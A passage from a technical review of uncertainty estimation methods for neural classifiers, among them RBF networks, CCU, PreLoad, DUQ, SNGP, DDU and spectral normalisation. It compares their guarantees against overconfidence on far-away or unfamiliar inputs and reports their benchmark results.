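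RBF networks nevertheless never became the standard choice for images. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) report in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* that convolutional networks with an RBF output layer existed in 1998, but people soon switched to softmax because the RBF versions were hard to scale and train. The stored points moved during training, and the gradients vanished. With $\gamma = 1$, the slope of $e^{-\gamma d^2}$ is 0.74 at a distance of 1 but about $10^{-10}$ at a distance of 5, so a picture that starts far from its class's stored point hardly changes the weights. Methods that compare raw pictures with such a kernel have also generalised poorly, because the distance between pixels is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

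### Density models of data and noise

Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to get a similar guarantee for neural networks. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, solved it by adding two density models to an ordinary ReLU classifier. One estimates how common an input is among valid pictures, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the other how common it is among all other pictures, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The final prediction has the form that ProoD later adopted, with a weight of $q(x)$ on the classifier's probabilities and the rest on the uniform distribution. In this method the two densities determine the weight:

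$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of other pictures to valid ones, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. They call the method CCU, for certified certain uncertainty. Mixing in the uniform distribution changes the confidence but not the order of the classes.

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) derive the same form of prediction from a worst-case argument. The argument assumes that nothing is known about the true label outside the data and that an opponent may choose it. Assigning 10% to each of ten classes gives a log loss of 2.3 whichever label the opponent chooses, whereas assigning 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others gives a loss of 4.6 if the opponent chooses one of the others. The uniform prediction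 therefore has the lowest worst-case loss, though it is too cautious when the unfamiliar object is related to a known class, as a pickup truck is to a truck.

Meinke and Hein use a mixture of 100 Gaussians for each density. Such a mixture is a weak model of photographs, but its behaviour far from the training data is easier to control than that of more powerful generative models. They keep every Gaussian for other pictures at least twice as wide as the widest one for valid pictures, so $p_{\text{in}}$ always falls faster than the density for other pictures.

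In the simplest case, the two densities are single Gaussians with the same centre and widths $\sigma$ and $2\sigma$. In 784 dimensions, a typical valid input lies $28\sigma$ from the centre. The two densities are equal at $38.1\sigma$, and $q$ falls from 99% at $37.9\sigma$ to 1% at $38.2\sigma$. In high dimensions there is therefore a sharp border around the data, beyond which the classifier's output gets almost no weight.

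The theorem follows from an inequality that holds whatever the classifier outputs:

$$p_k(x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}\right)$$

As $x$ moves away from the data, the ratio of densities goes to zero and every class probability goes to $1/K$. With ten classes, a ratio below 0.011 keeps them all below 11%. Meinke and Hein also give an explicit distance at which this happens, as for the RBF network, and they bound the confidence throughout a ball of radius $R$ around a point. For this bound, they assume that the input could be $R$ closer to every valid centre and $R$ farther from every other centre.

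The test of CCU's bound used 200 uniform noise images per dataset. Around each image, it searched the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times the minimum, looking for an image that the method being tested would label with more confidence than it gives the median valid picture. The search succeeded for every noise image on all five datasets against normal training, an ensemble of five networks, and outlier exposure, but at most 3.5% of the time against ACET. CCU's rate was 0% by construction, because the test used only balls where the theorem already rules out success. The balls contained no training or test pictures, so the other methods' high confidence there was unjustified.

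Adding the guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly on most datasets. Test error rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10, but from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. CCU detected ordinary unfamiliar pictures about as well as outlier exposure, which trained on the same web pictures. A CIFAR-10 network separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 98.2% with CCU, 98.8% with outlier exposure and 95.8% with normal training. The guarantee therefore seems to come from the densities, and most of the improvement on ordinary unfamiliar pictures from training on the web pictures.

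### An extra class that outgrows the others

A density model is a heavy addition to a classifier. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, instead add one class for inputs that belong to none of the others, a method they call PreLoad. If $\phi(x)$ are the features before the last layer, an ordinary class has the logit $\langle w_k, \phi(x)\rangle + b_k$. The extra class has the logit

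$$f_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x)^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad w_j > 0$$

Far enough along a ray, the features of a ReLU network have the form $\alpha u + c$. The ordinary logits then grow at most in proportion to $\alpha$, while the extra logit grows with $\alpha^2$, because squares with positive weights can't cancel. The probability of every ordinary class therefore goes to zero. The theorem covers almost every input and excludes regions where the features stop changing.

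A separate theorem holds for any feature layers, but it only rules out an ordinary class's confidence tending to exactly 100%, so a limit of 99.99% is still possible. Neither theorem gives the distance at which its effect appears, and that distance can be large. Suppose a single feature equals $\alpha$, an ordinary class has the logit $2\alpha$, and the extra class has the logit $0.01\alpha^2 - 5$. The extra class takes over only at $\alpha \approx 202$, and at $\alpha = 100$ the ordinary class still leads it by 105 logits. If the weight on $\alpha^2$ is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the extra class takes over at $\alpha \approx 22$.

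Gal and Smith had argued that a "don't know" class can't work, because even a rotation-invariant classifier on the concentric spheres would need training examples at infinitely many radii. PreLoad doesn't need examples at large radii, because the square makes the extra class win at all of them, but it still needs examples within a bounded range. For instance, the earlier classifier that depends only on the input's length $r$ has logits 0 for the inner sphere and $46.05(r - 1.15)$ for the outer one. If it gets an extra class with the logit $100r^2 - 169$, both spheres keep their labels with at least 99.8% confidence, and an input of length 2 goes to the extra class, which leads by 192 logits. But the extra logit is lowest at the origin, so the all-zero input still gets the label "inner" with near-certainty. A network with more features could have one that rises towards the origin, but it would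 need training examples from there to learn to use it.

Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 random web images, then tested the networks on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 and on noise moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. PreLoad had an FPR@95 of 0.0% on all five datasets with both kinds of noise, while normal training had an FPR@95 of at least 99.4%.

An extra class with an ordinary linear logit gave unpredictable results. On CIFAR-10, its FPR@95 for scaled noise was 20%, with an error of 20 over five runs, as would happen if one network accepted all the noise and the other four rejected all of it. Without the square, chance in training apparently determines whether the extra class has the steepest slope far from the training data.

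The next table gives the FPR@95 for each dataset, averaged over six more realistic sets of unfamiliar inputs. DDU, which fits a density to the features, is described in more detail below.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10.9% | 70.6% | 23.7% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| DDU | 47.7% | 35.1% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 5.5% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
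| Extra class, linear logit | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 6.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

PreLoad does about as well here as a plain extra class, so the square matters mainly far from the data. Both do much better than outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found that an extra class worked less well. Rashid and colleagues did not search for inputs that fool the extra class, and they left training on adversarial examples to future work. The results of Nguyen and colleagues' fifteen rounds of retraining on MNIST are a reason to expect that such a search would succeed within the valid pixel range.

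### Measuring distance between features

The remaining methods measure distance after the network has turned the picture into features, where two pictures of the same object should be close together. Van Amersfoort and colleagues put an RBF layer on top of a deep network and call the result deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ. Each class $c$ has its own matrix $W_c$ and a stored centroid $e_c$, a moving average of the transformed features of its training pictures. The score for the class is

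$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c\,\phi(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of the centroid. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the setting in the *probly* benchmark, an average squared difference of 0.01 per coordinate gives a score of 61%, and one of 0.1 gives 0.7%. The scores don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be low.

DUQ also fixes the two training problems of older RBF networks. The moving average keeps the centroids stable. The loss contains $-\log K_c$ for the correct class, and the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the gradient grows with distance instead of vanishing. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, DUQ's accuracy was similar to that of softmax networks.

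Distance between features can't reveal an unfamiliar picture if the overlap that Pearce and colleagues describe occurs, for example if a shoe gets the same features as a 7. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. Nothing in the loss prevents it, so they add a penalty that keeps the gradient of the summed scores close to length 1:

$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\big\rVert^2 - 1\Big)^2$$

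A one-sided penalty, applied only to gradients above 1, would make the network smooth but still allow it to ignore its input. In tests on two interlocking crescents of points, it gave clearly worse uncertainty estimates than the two-sided version, which also penalizes gradients below 1. The two-sided penalty controls how the scores change only along the gradient, which is one direction out of 784 for a digit image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that their explanation of why it works is speculative.

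Liu and colleagues' method is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that uses the RBF kernel on the features. An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with one row per training picture, so SNGP approximates the kernel with $D$ random cosines,

$$\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos\big(b_j - \langle v_j, \phi(x)\rangle\big)$$

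whose $v_j$ and $b_j$ stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights on these cosines and the layers before them, and a Laplace approximation gives the covariance of the output weights.

In the original version, the variance of a logit can't exceed 1, so the variance alone lowers confidence only slightly. The formula for averaging a sigmoid over a Gaussian divides a two-class logit by at most 1.18 in this case, which lowers a confidence of 98.2% to 96.7%. Most of the drop in confidence has to come from the mean logit, which returns to zero when the features are far from those of all training pictures.

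Deep deterministic uncertainty, or DDU, adds a density model to a network after training. It fits one Gaussian per class to the features of the training images and treats a low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Softmax entropy still measures aleatoric uncertainty. DDU doesn't change the softmax, so a garbage input can still get a confidence of 100%, and the user has to check the density too.

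### Spectral normalisation

SNGP and DDU counter feature collapse by limiting the weights. Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weight matrix so that it can't stretch any vector by more than a chosen factor. In a residual network this also limits how far distances can shrink, because each block computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $a < 1$, the added term can cancel only part of the original difference:

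$$(1-a)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\leq\; \lVert (x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x'))\rVert \;\leq\; (1+a)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Over $B$ blocks, the two factors become $(1-a)^B$ and $(1+a)^B$. Ten blocks with $a = 0.5$ can still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. An image of static that starts 16 away from a digit could end up 0.016 away from it.

Even this weak bound assumes that a layer has as many outputs as inputs. Image networks usually have far fewer features than pixels, so some changes to the input must leave the features unchanged. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that preserving distance strictly is impossible and probably undesirable, because a tight limit pushes every block towards passing its input through unchanged. They recommend a looser limit.

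They also tested the two parts of SNGP separately on the crescents. With spectral normalisation alone, the network stayed confident far from the data. The Gaussian process alone left it confident near the unfamiliar test points, whose features had collapsed onto those of the training data. Only the combination had low confidence in both places. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) likewise concludes that a Gaussian process on deep features needs a constraint like spectral normalisation, and reports that its version beat the other single-pass methods at telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers.

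### Guarantees and track records

Several of these methods have no published theorem about scaled inputs, but the lemma about rays covers some of them. If the features of a ReLU network keep moving along a ray, their distance from every DDU Gaussian grows without limit. Their distance from every DUQ centroid does too, unless $W_c$ cancels the movement.

| Method | Where it measures distance | Behaviour as the input moves far away |
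|---|---|---|
| RBF network | pixels | uniform beyond a known distance (theorem) |
| CCU | rescaled pixels | uniform beyond a known distance (theorem) |
| PreLoad | size of the features | extra class wins at an unknown distance (theorem) |
| DUQ | features | all scores go to zero if the transformed features keep moving (from the lemma) |
| DDU | features | density goes to zero if the features keep moving (from the lemma); softmax unchanged |
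| SNGP | features | uniform with an exact Gaussian process if the features keep moving; with finitely many cosines, only bounded logits |

SNGP's cosines can in principle line up again far from the training data, although this is very unlikely when there are many of them. The evidence for SNGP is therefore experimental. Liu and colleagues report that it was competitive with ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, using the pretrained language model BERT, a set of chatbot queries. In 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still ranks it among the strongest single-model methods, with detection on a par with an ensemble's for little more computation than one pass. The survey's reservation is that SNGP describes only one of the many solutions training could have found.

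DUQ has been harder to use at scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it did not converge to a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty. After this change and careful tuning, DUQ scored 88.7 out of 100 (spread 6.3) at detecting house numbers, compared with 89.6 (spread 1.6) for DDU and 82.9 for an ensemble.

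DDU's results depend heavily on the test. It rejected all the noise that Rashid and colleagues had scaled by 10,000, as the lemma predicts. But it accepted 47.7% of the more realistic inputs for MNIST, over four times as many as plain softmax confidence did. The comparison somewhat disadvantages DDU, which was trained without web images. The MNIST network also had no residual connections, so spectral normalisation could not have kept its features apart.

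### Near the data

A guarantee about an input 10,000 times too bright is of little use if the same method fails on images with valid pixel values, and pixel distance is a poor way to tell digits from other images in that range. For example, a black-and-white 4 with 100 white pixels is at a distance of 10 from an entirely black image, but 14 from a copy of itself shifted so far that the strokes no longer overlap. Any distance threshold that accepts the shifted 4 also accepts the black image. Static with values only up to 0.3 is also about 10 away from the original 4, so the RBF network with $\gamma = 0.03$ has no guarantee there.

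Meinke and Hein acknowledge the problem and rescale the pixel space by the covariance of the training pictures. A change in a direction where these pictures hardly vary can then count up to a thousand times as much as an equal change in the direction where they vary most. Static ends up very far from the training pictures because it varies in all directions at once. The rescaling doesn't help with a picture that varies in the usual directions but shows the wrong thing. Gal and Smith note that no single distance threshold suits any dataset well, since the threshold should be small where training points are dense and larger where they are sparse.

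Measuring distance between features can solve this when the features ignore irrelevant differences. On the concentric spheres, a detector that compares only radii accepts every valid point and puts an input of length 2 at a distance of 0.7 from the data. But the distance can't reflect anything the features ignore, such as the difference between a photograph and a metamer matched at the feature layer.

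Van Amersfoort and colleagues show with a small example that the data may not determine what a network should ignore. Two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats the input $(1, 1000)$ like any other input with $x_1 = 1$. A doctor would want a warning if $x_2$ is a blood value, but the classifier is right to ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. A penalty that forces the network to respond to $x_2$ gives the warning in both cases, and can make classification harder because the features have to carry information that is irrelevant to the label.

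One of the detectors Meinke and Hein attacked scores an input by the distance of its last-layer features from the class averages, much as DDU does but without spectral normalisation. Its AUROC on plain uniform noise was between 94.3% and 100% on the five datasets. But when they searched the certified balls around noise images, they every time found an image that the detector scored as more familiar than the median in-distribution image, and the AUROC fell to 0.0% on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Spectral normalisation might make such images harder to find, but the lower bound on distances is too weak to rule them out.
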